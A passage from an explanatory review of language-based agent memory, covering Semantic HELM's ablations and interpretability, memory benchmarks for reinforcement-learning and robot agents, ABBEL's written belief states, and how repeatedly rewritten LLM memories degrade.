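- **CLIP for the current image.** As described earlier, the agent did worse when CLIP replaced the trained convolutional network.
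- **Learned features in the memory.** Here the researchers fed the memory with the output of the convolutional network in place of CLIP's words. People could no longer read the memory, and performance dropped drastically. At the start of training this network has not yet learned to tell a ball from a key, so it can't put anything useful into the memory.
- **An LSTM for the language model.** This agent received the same words, but an untrained LSTM had to learn how to store them. Its choice at the end of the corridor was no better than a coin toss. The researchers expect that it would learn eventually, since the ordinary LSTM agent did after about 5 million steps.
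- **A different image encoder.** CLIP comes with several image encoders. The researchers normally used a vision transformer (ViT-B/16). A ResNet-50, which is an older type of network, was much worse at telling the objects apart, and the agent learned much less.

The LSTM experiment is the most informative of these because it shows that converting images to words doesn't by itself make an agent learn quickly. The agent had a readable list of words as input, yet it learned nothing useful within the budget. Much of the speed seems to come from a memory that already works when training begins.

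HELM's earlier experiments in KeyCorridor also support this, even though HELM's tokens had no meaning. When Paischer and colleagues trained the language model's weights along with the policy, the agent learned more slowly than with a frozen model. A Transformer memory trained from scratch made no significant progress in 500,000 steps. A frozen language model with random weights also did worse than the pretrained one, so the agent benefited from what the model had learned from text. The type of network mattered less, since an LSTM pretrained on Wikipedia did almost as well as TransformerXL.

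The image encoder result shows a risk of using Semantic HELM on a new task. If the encoder matches two important objects with the same word, the difference between them is lost before the language model receives any input, and training cannot recover it.

### How can researchers tell whether a task needs memory?

Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, propose a more careful test than training one agent without memory. They train agents that are as similar as possible but receive different amounts of information about the environment. If the agents with more information do clearly better, the task is "memory-improvable", and a good memory should close at least part of the gap.

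Battleship, for example, has three versions. In the hardest, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit a ship, which gives a lower limit for performance. In the second, it sees a grid with all its earlier hits and misses, which shows what an agent with perfect memory could do. In the third, it also sees the ships. This gives an upper limit that memory usually can't reach, because a record of past shots doesn't reveal exactly where the remaining ships are.

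The method depends on keeping everything else equal, which is difficult. Tao and colleagues looked at simulated robots that learn to walk while some of their measurements, such as speed, are hidden. More often than not, agents with a recurrent memory beat memory-less agents, even though the memory-less agents had all the measurements. The recurrent network apparently helped for reasons unrelated to the missing information. The width of the networks and the number of environments running in parallel also changed the results. HELM's improvement with random noise is another example of this problem.

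Tao and colleagues' benchmark, POBAX, contains only tasks that passed the test with their recommended settings. One task, much like MiniGrid-Memory, is a T-shaped maze where the agent learns at the start which way to turn at the end. Others include Battleship on a 10 by 10 grid, mazes in which the agent sees only a few squares, and a survival game that hides the player's inventory. They tested two recurrent agents and a Transformer agent with 30 seeds. All three did better than the memory-less agent and worse than the agent with extra information.

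None of these agents had a language memory, and nobody appears to have run Semantic HELM on POBAX. Battleship would expose a weakness in Semantic HELM, which doesn't store the agent's actions. The agent wouldn't need CLIP, because "hit" and "miss" are already words, but a memory of "miss, miss, hit" is of little use without a record of where the shots went.

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that agents in older tasks, such as those in MiniWorld and DeepMind Lab (another set of 3D worlds), often rely on perceptual shortcuts when they appear to use long-term memory, which fits what Paischer and colleagues found in MiniWorld. The 2026 paper also tests whether agents can replace an old belief when the situation changes. Neither the corridor nor continuous recognition tests this, because the facts the agent has to remember, such as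 that the first room holds a ball or that it has already seen an object, stay true.

*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) argues that researchers usually test agents with memory on tasks they designed for their own method. It offers 32 robot tasks in 12 categories and specifies what the robot has to remember in each one. *Remember what you did?* (2026) uses more controlled 2D tasks, in which a robot pushes T-shaped blocks. The physics stays the same across these tasks, and only the kind of missing information changes. The paper compares its agent with one that has no memory but produces its actions in the same way.

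*DolphinBench* (2026) sets a strict standard for testing memory in language-model agents. An agent with perfect memory should be able to pass each test, and an agent without memory should not. MiniGrid-Memory comes close to this standard, but an agent without memory can still guess right half the time.

### Language memories on newer robot benchmarks

Some language memories have been tested this way, but in robotics, where the agents learned by imitating demonstrations and not from reward. In *RoboMME*, Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) built 16 simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to count, keep track of hidden objects, recognise an object again or copy a movement. They gave different memories to the same robot policy, π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into movements.

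Their language memory is a list of subgoals such as "pick up the green cube", sometimes with the cube's position in the image. At each step, a vision-language model generates the next subgoal from the current image and the earlier subgoals. The researchers also tested a version in which the simulator supplied the correct subgoals. The visual memory stores features from past images sampled at even intervals. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes on five of the tasks for the best version of each memory.

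| Task | No memory | Language memory | Visual memory | Correct subgoals from simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cube a set number of times | 42.9 | 92.7 | 87.3 | 100.0 |
| Swing a cube back and forth a set number of times | 35.6 | 7.3 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Find a covered cube after watching a video | 20.4 | 88.7 | 32.7 | 98.8 |
| Press a button when a moving cube reaches the target | 6.7 | 0.0 | 42.0 | 49.7 |
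| Copy a pattern of straight movements | 2.9 | 6.7 | 53.6 | 97.0 |
| Average of all 16 tasks | 17.9 | 32.7 | 44.5 | 84.1 |

The language memory nearly doubled the score of the robot with no memory, although the visual memory did better on average. Results for individual tasks were much more uneven. The language memory worked very well for finding a covered cube, where the robot needs only one correct position. For swinging a cube back and forth, the robot with the language memory did far worse than the robot with no memory. When given correct subgoals, the robot succeeded in every episode of that task, so words can express what it needs to know, and the model that wrote the subgoals evidently got them wrong.

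The 84.1% may overstate what a perfect language memory could achieve, because the simulator's subgoals specify what the robot should do next as well as recording the past. Part of the gap between 32.7% and 84.1% may therefore come from better decisions rather than better memory. Even with correct subgoals, the robot succeeded in only about half of the episodes of the button task, where timing matters more than any information a sentence could record.

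*HeLM*, the robot memory that stores short texts about events, was tested on the LIBERO-Mem benchmark. According to *LTM* (2026), the benchmark's ten tasks require a robot to track how objects move, the order in which it handled them, how they relate to each other and where they are when hidden. A robot policy without memory succeeded in 36.5% of trials and HeLM in 58.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from six tasks, where success rose from 10.0% to 45.8%. On two others, both systems scored 87.5%, so even a benchmark designed to test memory can contain tasks that hardly need it.

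HeLM's success rate fell from 58.5% to 12.0% when its text memory was removed. Crediting memory with the whole difference would be misleading. HeLM's planner gives commands to the robot policy, and a planner that doesn't know what the robot has already done can give harmful ones. The policy succeeded 36.5% of the time with no planner, so that is the fairer baseline.

HeLM and RoboMME reach different conclusions about whether words or images make the better memory. In tests on a real robot, HeLM compared its text memory with a version that stored images of the same events. On tasks with a single instruction, the robot completed everything in the right order and stopped properly in 81.3% of trials with text, against 29.3% with images. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference. HeLM's robot had to remember things like how often it had pressed a button or which drawers it had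 searched, which are easy to put into a few words, while RoboMME also includes movements that are hard to describe. The visual memories also differed. HeLM's image version gave stored images to the planner, which made more errors as they accumulated, while the best visual memory in RoboMME fed image features directly into the part of the policy that controls movement.

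## What can a person learn by reading the stored words?

In environments that look fairly realistic, most of Semantic HELM's stored words fit what the agent saw. Reading them helped Paischer and colleagues find faults in their system. In the corridor task, which takes place in a plain grid world, the words were wrong but the agent still succeeded. Nobody appears to have tested whether people outside the team can use such a memory to understand an agent.

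### What the researchers found in the memory

The researchers put the stored words next to images from sample episodes. In Avalon, the survival game, most of the words named something in the image. Most were also right in continuous recognition, where the agent has to spot repeated objects on a monitor. Results were mixed in MiniWorld, which has simple 3D rooms. CLIP picked up colours and shapes there, but it also returned so many unrelated words that the researchers called the results uninspiring.

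The table lists some of the mistakes they reported.

| Environment | What the agent saw | Stored word |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor task | A ball | "miner" |
| Corridor task | A key | "narrow" |
| Avalon | The feelers of an attacking bee, close up | "sword" |
| Avalon | The same bee, dead | "crab" |
| Continuous recognition | Two different objects | "icon" for both |
| Continuous recognition | Two other objects | "tuber" for both |

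The word "miner" misleads a reader but does the agent no harm, because the key gets a different word. "Icon" hurts the agent because two objects share it. If the agent stores "icon" for the first object and the second appears a hundred steps later, it can't tell from its memory which of the two it saw earlier, so it may well treat the new object as a repeat and lose the point.

### How reading the memory exposed a fault

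The agent stored the same word for different objects, so the researchers could see that it had already lost the difference between them by that point. That left CLIP or the image as the cause. The researchers suspected the image because the simulator shrinks each picture before the agent receives it. When they gave CLIP sharper pictures of the same objects, it matched them to different words.

With an LSTM, a researcher would have seen only that the agent sometimes swiped the wrong way. She would have had to suspect that the agent was confusing those objects before she could use a second program to look for the cause in the hidden state.

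The researchers looked up the words again but did not train an agent on the sharper pictures, because the task was already slow to run. We therefore don't know how many points the agent lost because of the fault. They also suggest storing more than one word per image, since the agent stored only one in this task.

Reading the stored words led the researchers to their Avalon prompts and to the idea of skipping images there. So the memory has been useful for debugging, at least to the people who built it.

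### Why the words fit in some environments and not in others

CLIP learned from pictures on the web, few of which look like a MiniGrid corridor. In 2022, Paischer and colleagues listed the five words closest to each of the two views in the corridor task. Both lists contained "miner", "narrow", "cross" and "pixel". The fifth word was "pong" for the view with the ball and "sword" for the view with the key. These two words are loosely related to the objects, since Pong is a game with a ball and a key is long and thin like a sword, but an agent that stores only the top word keeps neither of them.

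The image encoder also affects which words are stored. The researchers compared two CLIP encoders, and the ResNet-50 generally gave more unrelated words than the vision transformer they normally used.

Prompts made a difference in Avalon and Psychlab, but not in MiniGrid or MiniWorld. A standard set of prompts written for classifying photos didn't get rid of the words "screenshot" and "biome" in Avalon, so somebody had to spot the pattern in the results and write new prompts by hand.

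For MiniGrid, they propose adding phrases about the task to the list of candidate words. To fix mistakes like the one with the bee, they think CLIP would need some training on images from the environment, as another group had done for Minecraft. Either step would probably make the words more accurate but give up some of the convenience of using CLIP off the shelf.

Full captions followed a similar pattern. BLIP-2 made mistakes in its captions of the corridor and the frog in Avalon, but described another Avalon image very accurately. For two Psychlab images, it named the objects correctly and added that they were on a screen. Every image in the task shows objects on a screen, so this detail takes up room in the memory without giving a reader useful information.

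### Does it matter what the words mean?

Paischer and colleagues tested this in the corridor with a variant called HELMv2-Ret, which rescales CLIP's image vector as HELMv2 does, then replaces it with the closest token. The language model therefore receives real words, as in Semantic HELM, but the pairing of words with images is arbitrary. The agent did drastically worse, and the researchers took this as a sign that meaning is important.

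That is hard to reconcile with "miner" and "narrow", which were wrong but worked fine, and with a 2022 experiment by Paischer and colleagues. They compared HELMv2 with two agents that rotate CLIP's vectors. One used the rotation based on shared words, which keeps much of the meaning. The other used a random rotation, which keeps the angles between images but did about as badly as HELMv2 on the test with captioned photos. They found no statistically significant difference among the three agents in the corridor task, the other MiniGrid tasks or MiniWorld. This fits their conclusion that CLIP's ability to tell images apart is what matters for HELMv2.

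The paper notes that CLIP extracts little meaning from such simple images, so the first rotation had little meaning to preserve. The experiment shows that meaning wasn't needed in these environments, but it can't show that meaning would be useless in a realistic one.

HELMv2, which uses arbitrary vectors, solves the corridor, while HELMv2-Ret, which uses arbitrary words, does not. Both lose the image's meaning, so that loss can't be what caused HELMv2-Ret to fail. The cause is probably its extra step of picking the closest token, which discards everything about the image except which token was closest.

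Suppose the ball's vector has a similarity of 0.12 to token A and 0.10 to token B, and the key's vector has similarities of 0.11 and 0.10. HELMv2 passes on a different vector for each object, but HELMv2-Ret passes on token A for both, so the agent can no longer do better than guess.

Another experiment from 2022, by Paischer and colleagues, supports this. They tested an agent that turned CLIP's rescaled vector into a blend of token embeddings, a softer form of picking the closest token. The agent performed much better in both MiniGrid and MiniWorld when they removed the blending and passed on the vector directly. They attribute the blended version's worse performance to the same collapse that affected HELM.

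All three results can be explained if the memory only needs to receive one thing for a ball and reliably something else for a key. "Miner" and "narrow" meet this condition, and so do randomly rotated vectors. HELMv2-Ret's words probably didn't, but we can't be sure because the researchers did not report how often HELMv2-Ret gave both objects the same word.

The encoder may also have affected the result. HELMv2-Ret is a small modification of HELMv2, so it may have used the same ResNet-50 encoder as the published HELMv2. Semantic HELM learned much less with that encoder.

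An encoder that tells images apart better doesn't always produce a more successful agent. In 2022 Paischer and colleagues measured how similar the ball and key vectors were with four image encoders, then trained an agent with each. The CLIP vision transformer separated the objects best, with a similarity of 0.73, but the most successful agent used an encoder trained on labelled photos, with a similarity of 0.83. The agent that used rescaled pixels, with a similarity of 0.99, failed altogether. Perhaps the vectors only have to differ enough for the language model to preserve the difference, and further separation doesn't help.

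The same reasoning could explain Semantic HELM's large lead over HELMv2 in continuous recognition. Picking the closest word discards small differences between images. This is harmful if the difference is between a ball and a key, but useful if it is between two slightly different views of the same object, because the agent then stores the same word both times. Accurate words may have helped too. Researchers could test this by shuffling the word list once before training, so that every "apple" becomes "river", for example. The words would be as distinct and consistent as before, but they would no longer describe the objects. If the agent did just as well, its success would not depend on the words' meaning. Paischer and colleagues did not run this test, though they do conclude in their conference slides that meaning isn't always important if the encoder can tell objects apart.

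### Descriptions and labels

The meaning of the stored words matters a great deal to a reader. If the memory contains "frog" when the agent saw a frog, anyone who knows English can understand it. But if it contains "miner" when the agent saw a ball, the word is only a label, and a reader needs a dictionary that translates "miner" as "ball". Somebody has to compile that dictionary by looking at the images.

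Such a dictionary would last longer than one for the original HELM, because Semantic HELM's word lookup has no random part and gives the same word for the same image in every run. But a new encoder, resolution or set of prompts could change the words, and the dictionary wouldn't cover objects its author never checked.

A wrong word can also be more misleading when it is plausible. A grid world with a ball and a key has no miners, so a reader who sees "miner" can tell that something is wrong. A sword is plausible in a survival game, so someone who read "sword" without the image would probably conclude that the agent had seen a weapon, when a bee was actually attacking it.

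### Can people other than the researchers use it?

The evidence so far consists of examples that the researchers chose and inspected themselves. They say most words are correct but don't give an error rate, and their appendix contains no study with independent readers. They also had the images in front of them, which makes it much easier to see that "crab" refers to a dead bee. The Avalon examples came from an agent that acted at random, so they show how well the words fit the images but not whether the words help explain a trained agent's choices.

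The paper's claims became narrower over time. Paischer and colleagues first called Semantic HELM "An Interpretable Memory" and presented it as a way to understand the agent's decision-making. The later title is "A Human-Readable Memory", and the later abstract focuses on checking what the agent has stored. The inspections support the later claim much better.

Other researchers have tested whether explanations help people understand an agent, though not with a language memory. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 29 participants watched agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission and predicted their next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers produced the explanations by training a decision tree to imitate the agent, taking the rules the tree applied in the current situation, and having a language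 model rewrite them as ordinary prose.

These explanations multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 4 compared with no explanation. Someone who would be right half the time without an explanation would be right about 80% of the time with one. Participants did about as well with these explanations as with a human expert's.

Some readable text didn't help people predict the agent's behaviour. The odds of a correct prediction were 18 times higher with the prose explanations than with the tree's rules written out as text, and 14 times higher than with explanations that a language model wrote from examples of the agent's behaviour, without the rules. The prose explanations raised the odds only fourfold compared with no explanation, so both alternatives may have been worse than no explanation, although the researchers didn't test this directly. A list of stored words is arguably closer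 to the written-out rules than to the prose, so we shouldn't assume that people can predict an agent's behaviour from it.

Participants were also poor judges of what they read. They predicted far better with the prose explanations than with the ones written without the rules, but they did not significantly prefer them. The false statements they flagged were not significantly related to the ones actually there. A study of 29 university students can't settle the question, but the results suggest that readers might not notice errors such as a bee recorded as a "sword".

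*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a different test, in which 70 participants tried to find the cause of an agent's failure. The trained agent tried to make coffee in a small game world where someone had removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants had to pick the right object and type of tampering from 16 combinations. All participants got a video and four snapshots, and 37 also got generated pictures of what the world would have had to look like for the agent to act correctly. The paper reports that these pictures significantly improved people's understanding, but they aren't words and don't show what the agent remembered.

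Two earlier papers also asked people to predict what an agent would do. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) asked whether the agent would go up or down, and the alternative explanations included a heatmap and a sentence giving the expected reward of each path. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) used a simulated car on a highway, gave five possible answers per question, and compared explanations in different formats.

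Even when people understand every sentence, they may not know which one made a difference. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 participants with university degrees read a language model's step-by-step reasoning. In each of 50 questions, they chose which of four earlier steps had caused a later one. As the title indicates, their reading did not match the real dependencies. Someone who reads thirty stored words to find out which one made the agent go left faces much the same problem, although reasoning texts are not memories.

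Such a study of a language memory would be easy to run on the corridor task. Researchers could show people the stored words and the view at the split, but not the first room, and ask which way the agent will turn. Readers who see only "miner" should be right about half the time. A second group could also get the dictionary, and a third could get words that correctly name the object. Comparing the groups would show how much the words themselves help readers predict the turn, and how much knowing the code helps.

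## How does an agent write its own memory in sentences, and what goes wrong?

Semantic HELM can store only single words from a fixed list, and it looks them up regardless of the agent's goal. An agent that is itself a language model can write its memory in sentences, so it can record its own actions, how objects are arranged and what it has worked out so far. But it can also write false statements or leave out something it will need later. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found both problems, and one study found that repeatedly rewriting a good memory can make it worse than having no memory.

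An early example is Generative Agents, a 2023 system by Park and colleagues that uses language models to imitate human behaviour. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's memory as a stream of entries in ordinary language. The system uses several signals to pick out the entries an agent needs, and summarises past interactions into more general reflections. A stream like this keeps growing, so the agent has to search it. The alternative is to keep one short text and rewrite it at every step.

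### One call to update the memory, another to act

*ABBEL*, short for Acting through Belief Bottlenecks Expressed in Language, describes a design of this second kind (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026).

They compare it with a full-context agent, a language-model agent that sees its whole interaction history at every step. The language model π receives the task instructions $p_I$, the history $h_t$ and a prompt $p_a$ that asks for the next action:

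$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p_I, h_t, p_a), \qquad h_t = \langle a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1} \rangle$$

The model therefore has more to read at each step.

ABBEL replaces the history with a written belief state, $b_t$, a text in which the agent records what it currently takes to be true of its task. The agent calls the language model twice per step. The first call updates the belief state from the old one, the last action and the new observation:

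$$b_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p_I, p_b, b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

The prompt $p_b$ asks the model to include all important new information and to write nothing about future actions. The model may reason before it answers, but the agent keeps only the finished belief state. The second call chooses an action from that text alone:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p_I, b_t, p_a)$$

ABBEL has a stricter text bottleneck than Semantic HELM, which has a separate route for the current image. In ABBEL, even the latest observation can affect the action only if the model writes it down. ABBEL also differs from agents such as MEM1, which carry their reasoning forward as part of their memory.

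The first call takes the same inputs as Kaelbling and colleagues' formula for updating a belief state. But a language model writes the result instead of calculating it with the formula, so the result is not guaranteed to be correct.

Lidayan and colleagues give an example from Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a five-letter word. The secret word is GUARD. The agent has written in its belief state that the word doesn't contain C, O, N or Y, and that it contains an R somewhere other than second place. The agent guesses STARE and learns that S, T and E are absent, while A and R are in the right places. Its new belief state lists all seven excluded letters and puts A third and R fourth.

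This update is almost perfect, but it drops the earlier fact that R can't be the second letter. That would matter if the word had two Rs. The omission is harmless here because hardly any English word has an R on both sides of a central A, but in other games a similar mistake can keep the agent from finding the answer.

### How a wrong assumption can lose the answer

Suppose an agent has to find a three-digit code. Each digit is from 0 to 9, and digits may repeat. After each guess, the agent learns whether each digit is correct, misplaced or absent.

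It guesses 1-2-3 and learns that 1 is misplaced, 2 is correct and 3 is absent. The second digit must therefore be 2. The 1 can't come first, so it must come third. The first digit can be anything except 1 and 3, which leaves eight codes:

0-2-1, 2-2-1, 4-2-1, 5-2-1, 6-2-1, 7-2-1, 8-2-1 and 9-2-1.

Suppose the agent wrongly assumes digits can't repeat. It writes, "The code ends in 2-1. The first digit is 0, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9." This leaves seven codes and wrongly rules out 2-2-1. If all eight codes are equally likely, the mistake makes no difference in seven games out of eight, so a researcher who looks only at success rates could easily miss it.

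If the code is 2-2-1, the game might continue like this:

| Guess | Feedback | First digits left in the agent's memory | First digits that are really possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-4-5 | All absent | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| 6-7-8 | All absent | 9 | 2, 9 |
| 9-2-1 | 9 absent, 2 and 1 correct | None | 2 |

The agent now has a contradiction, but its memory doesn't show where the mistake is. A full-context agent could check the feedback on 1-2-3 and see that nothing ruled out a second 2. The ABBEL agent no longer has that feedback. It might still recover by rereading the rules, but it has already used four guesses and may run out before it finds the code.

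### How well do untrained models keep their own memory?

Lidayan and colleagues tested three language models on five text-based tasks, without training the models to write belief states. The agent had six guesses in Wordle and twelve in Mastermind, where it had to find a four-digit code and the feedback gave only how many digits were correct and how many were misplaced. The other three tasks were Twenty Questions, guessing a city, and diagnosing a customer's faulty device or car. Each allowed 20 steps, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, answered the agent's questions.

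Each model tried 40 instances of each task. The table compares ABBEL with a full-context agent that used the same model.

| Model | Largest fall in success with ABBEL | Average length of belief state at step 20, compared with full history |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 50% | 21% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 52% |

Each fall in success is that model's worst result, so the typical loss was smaller. The researchers don't specify whether the falls are relative or in percentage points. With 40 attempts, a success rate of around 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences on a single task could be due to chance.

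A third agent also wrote belief states but could still read the full history. This separates the effect of writing a memory from the effect of losing the original record. Where ABBEL did significantly worse than the full-context agent, it generally did worse than the third agent too. So the problem seems to be the information missing from the memory, rather than the extra work of writing it.

The shorter memory also reduced the amount of reasoning. When DeepSeek R1 saw the full history, it often began by working out again what it already knew. On tasks where ABBEL did about as well as the full-context agent, R1 used 62% fewer reasoning tokens to choose an action from the belief state, and 24% fewer in total when the reasoning needed to update the memory was included.

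The three models came out between late 2024 and mid-2025, so these percentages may not apply to current models. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least, which suggests that models can differ a lot in how well they write their own memory.

### What did reading the belief states reveal?

The researchers could often trace a drop in success to particular belief states. Some omitted information, some described past events that never happened, and some contained reasoning mistakes, such as assuming that a Mastermind code can't repeat a digit. These errors were most common in Wordle and Mastermind, where each update takes careful reasoning, and they carried over into later belief states.

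In one Mastermind game, an invented memory led R1 to rule out the correct code, 4-5-1-8. R1 guessed 4-5-1-7 and learned that three digits were correct and none was misplaced. Given its previous belief state, three codes were still possible: 4-5-1-8, 4-5-2-7 and 4-5-3-7. But R1's reasoning cited feedback on an earlier guess that it had never made. R1 concluded that the last digit had to be 7 and wrote down only 4-5-2-7 and 4-5-3-7.

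The new belief state looks reasonable on its own. A reader can find the mistake by redoing the update from the previous belief state and the latest feedback, then comparing the results. This shows which code went missing, but not why. To find the invented feedback, the reader also needs R1's reasoning, which ABBEL doesn't keep in memory. A readable memory is therefore much easier to check if researchers save the observations and reasoning separately.

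How the agent writes also affects how easily people can find a mistake. In a game of Twenty Questions where the answer was "waistcoat", Gemini's belief state after 15 questions was a numbered list of 15 facts followed by several paragraphs of analysis. One fact was that the garment had short sleeves. A waistcoat has no sleeves, so either GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong reply or Gemini recorded the reply wrongly, and a reader knows which fact to check.

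In its own game with the same answer, R1 wrote a single paragraph about a strapless, sleeveless piece of formal bridal wear. This description is also wrong, and because it blends the answers together, a reader can't tell which one first suggested a wedding. Gemini's habit of copying every answer made its memory easier to check, but sometimes longer than the history it was meant to replace.

### Why can't a summary add information?

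Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe how a summary comes about as a chain:

$$s_t \rightarrow h_t \rightarrow m_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the true situation, $h_t$ is the history and $m_t$ is the summary. The model that writes the summary can't see the true situation. It learns about it only through the history, so the summary can't contain more information about the situation than the history does. In information theory this is called the data-processing inequality:

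$$I(s_t; m_t) \le I(s_t; h_t)$$

Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much you learn about one thing, on average, from knowing another. A language model also has general knowledge, such as which words exist in English, but a full-context agent can use that knowledge too.

Suppose the agent in the code game responds to its first feedback by writing, "The code contains 1 and 2 but not 3." This is clear and true, but the agent would write the same sentence if 1 had been correct and 2 misplaced. In the actual game, the code ends in 2-1. In the other game, it starts with 1 and ends with 2. No code fits both, so a guess like 4-2-1 could win only the actual game. An agent that has only the sentence can't tell which game it is in.

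The feedback narrowed 1,000 codes to eight, but the sentence leaves 48. The agent can't get back to eight by reasoning about the sentence; it needs another guess. In ABBEL, the agent writes each belief state from the previous one, so such losses can add up over many steps.

Leaving out information does not always harm the agent. The list of eight codes omits the original guess and feedback, but it contains everything the agent needs to choose its next guess. Kaelbling and colleagues' belief state has this property in general. A good summary can also be easier to use than the history, as it was for R1. Writing a good summary is difficult because, as with captions, the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need.

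### What happens when an agent keeps rewriting its memory?

ABBEL's memory lasts for one task. Other agents keep a collection of lessons from earlier tasks and update it as they gain experience. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied how repeated updates affect these lessons. Many of their experiments used ARC-AGI-style puzzles, in which a solver sees coloured grids before and after a change and has to work out the rule.

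In one experiment, GPT-5.4 worked through 19 puzzles that it had already solved without a memory. After each puzzle, the researchers gave it the correct solution and it updated its lessons. By the tenth round, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved nearly all of them. Over ten repeats the difference was smaller, averaging 70.0% for lessons written at once and 55.8% for lessons updated one puzzle at a time.

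Choosing puzzles the model had already solved exaggerates the damage, because some of those successes may have been lucky. A larger test reduces this problem by comparing averages over ten runs. On 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 succeeded 58.5% of the time without a memory, 55.1% after one round of memory updates and 38.5% after ten rounds.

Newer and stronger models had the same problem when they managed their own memory. The researchers let four models inspect, revise and delete their notes as they liked, then tested them on 50 puzzles.

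| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best score is probably a little too high because it is the highest of several measurements. Still, two of the models ended with lower scores than they had without a memory, and GLM 5.2 lost its entire gain. Only Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited from its notes after 400 updates.

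A longer prompt doesn't explain the decline. When the researchers filled the prompt with up to about 790,000 tokens of other puzzles, accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points.

An early version of one lesson was an instruction to compute a measure such as "max size". After 50 rewrites by GPT-5-mini, the instruction was to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute". The new wording sounds more general, but it omits size, the property that mattered.

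Another memory contained advice for ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. GPT-5.4 wrote the ten original lessons, and a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, then rewrote the memory 200 times. By the end, 21 of its 38 entries opened with advice to light up objects with a desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. Two entries were identical, and useful information had disappeared, such as that the agent can cool something at the fridge without putting it inside. The largest of the three agents that used this memory completed 41 of the 48 tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final version, and 19 without any memory.

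In a related run, a single update merged 50 entries into one. The memory shrank from 48,506 characters to 1,960, and the same agent's successes fell from 37 to 24.

To find out which part of the updating caused the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do after each puzzle. The scores are for new puzzles after 400 updates.

| How the agent updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
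| No memory | 38.6% |
| It can rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| It can see old lessons but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| It can add and delete lessons but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| It can only add lessons and can't see the old ones | 70.0% |
| It keeps the solved puzzles themselves and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

The table doesn't clearly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Banning rewriting raised accuracy by only 6.8 points, about as much as the score with rewriting varied from run to run. Hiding the old lessons as well raised it by another 20 points, so the model's earlier mistakes may have influenced what it wrote next. But hiding them didn't help when the agent updated its memory after every eight puzzles.

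These experiments don't show that an ABBEL agent would decline in the same way. Its tasks lasted at most 20 steps, far fewer than 400, and new feedback during a game can contradict a wrong belief. But in both cases a language model relies on its own earlier text, so a mistake in that text can spread.

### Does it help to keep the original record?

The last row of the table suggests a simple remedy, keeping records of past episodes without rewriting them. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 52% of tasks without a memory and 91% with records of past episodes. The best of three methods that turn episodes into general lessons reached 75%. The episode records were also summaries written by a language model, but the model wrote each one once, from a single episode.

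Records didn't always work better than lessons. In AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 74% of tasks with the best set of lessons and at most 70% with records. Records also grow without limit, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent that keeps everything has the same problem as a full-context agent.

An agent could write lessons less often. GPT-5.4's final accuracy was 59.0% when it updated its lessons after every 32 puzzles and 43.2% when it updated them after each one. Having more examples at once probably helped the model identify which puzzles belonged together.

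It is less clear whether agents can decide when to write a lesson. In one set of experiments, agents with this choice mostly kept the original episodes and generally did better than agents that had to write lessons every time. But in ten repeated runs, GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the choice when it saw one puzzle at a time (49.0% against 43.2%) and worse when it saw eight (39.8% against 47.8%).

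A person reading the memory can also use the original record to check whether a summary is true, even if the agent never looks at the record again.

### Could the memory hold several possibilities?

Liao and colleagues address a different problem: a memory often records a guess as a fact. In their example, an agent tries to use an online service, API X, several times and gets no response. It writes "API X failed" and never tries the service again. If the service was only limiting requests for a while, the agent never finds out that its memory is wrong.

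Their system, Belief Memory, can store both explanations, each with a number for how confident the agent is. When new evidence supports an explanation, the system raises its confidence *p* according to the strength of the evidence, Δ:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\big(1 - (1 - p)(1 - \Delta),\ 0.99\big)$$

If "API X has failed" has a confidence of 0.7 and another timeout counts as evidence of strength 0.6, the new confidence is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88. If the agent then sees evidence for a competing explanation, the system lowers the confidence to 0.25. When the agent looks up the service later, it sees the competing explanations and their numbers, which a person reading the memory can also see.

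Liao and colleagues point out that the numbers are a language model's uncalibrated confidence scores, even though they look like probabilities. The scores for competing explanations don't have to add up to 1. The formula also treats each piece of evidence as independent, although three timeouts in the same minute may well have a single cause.

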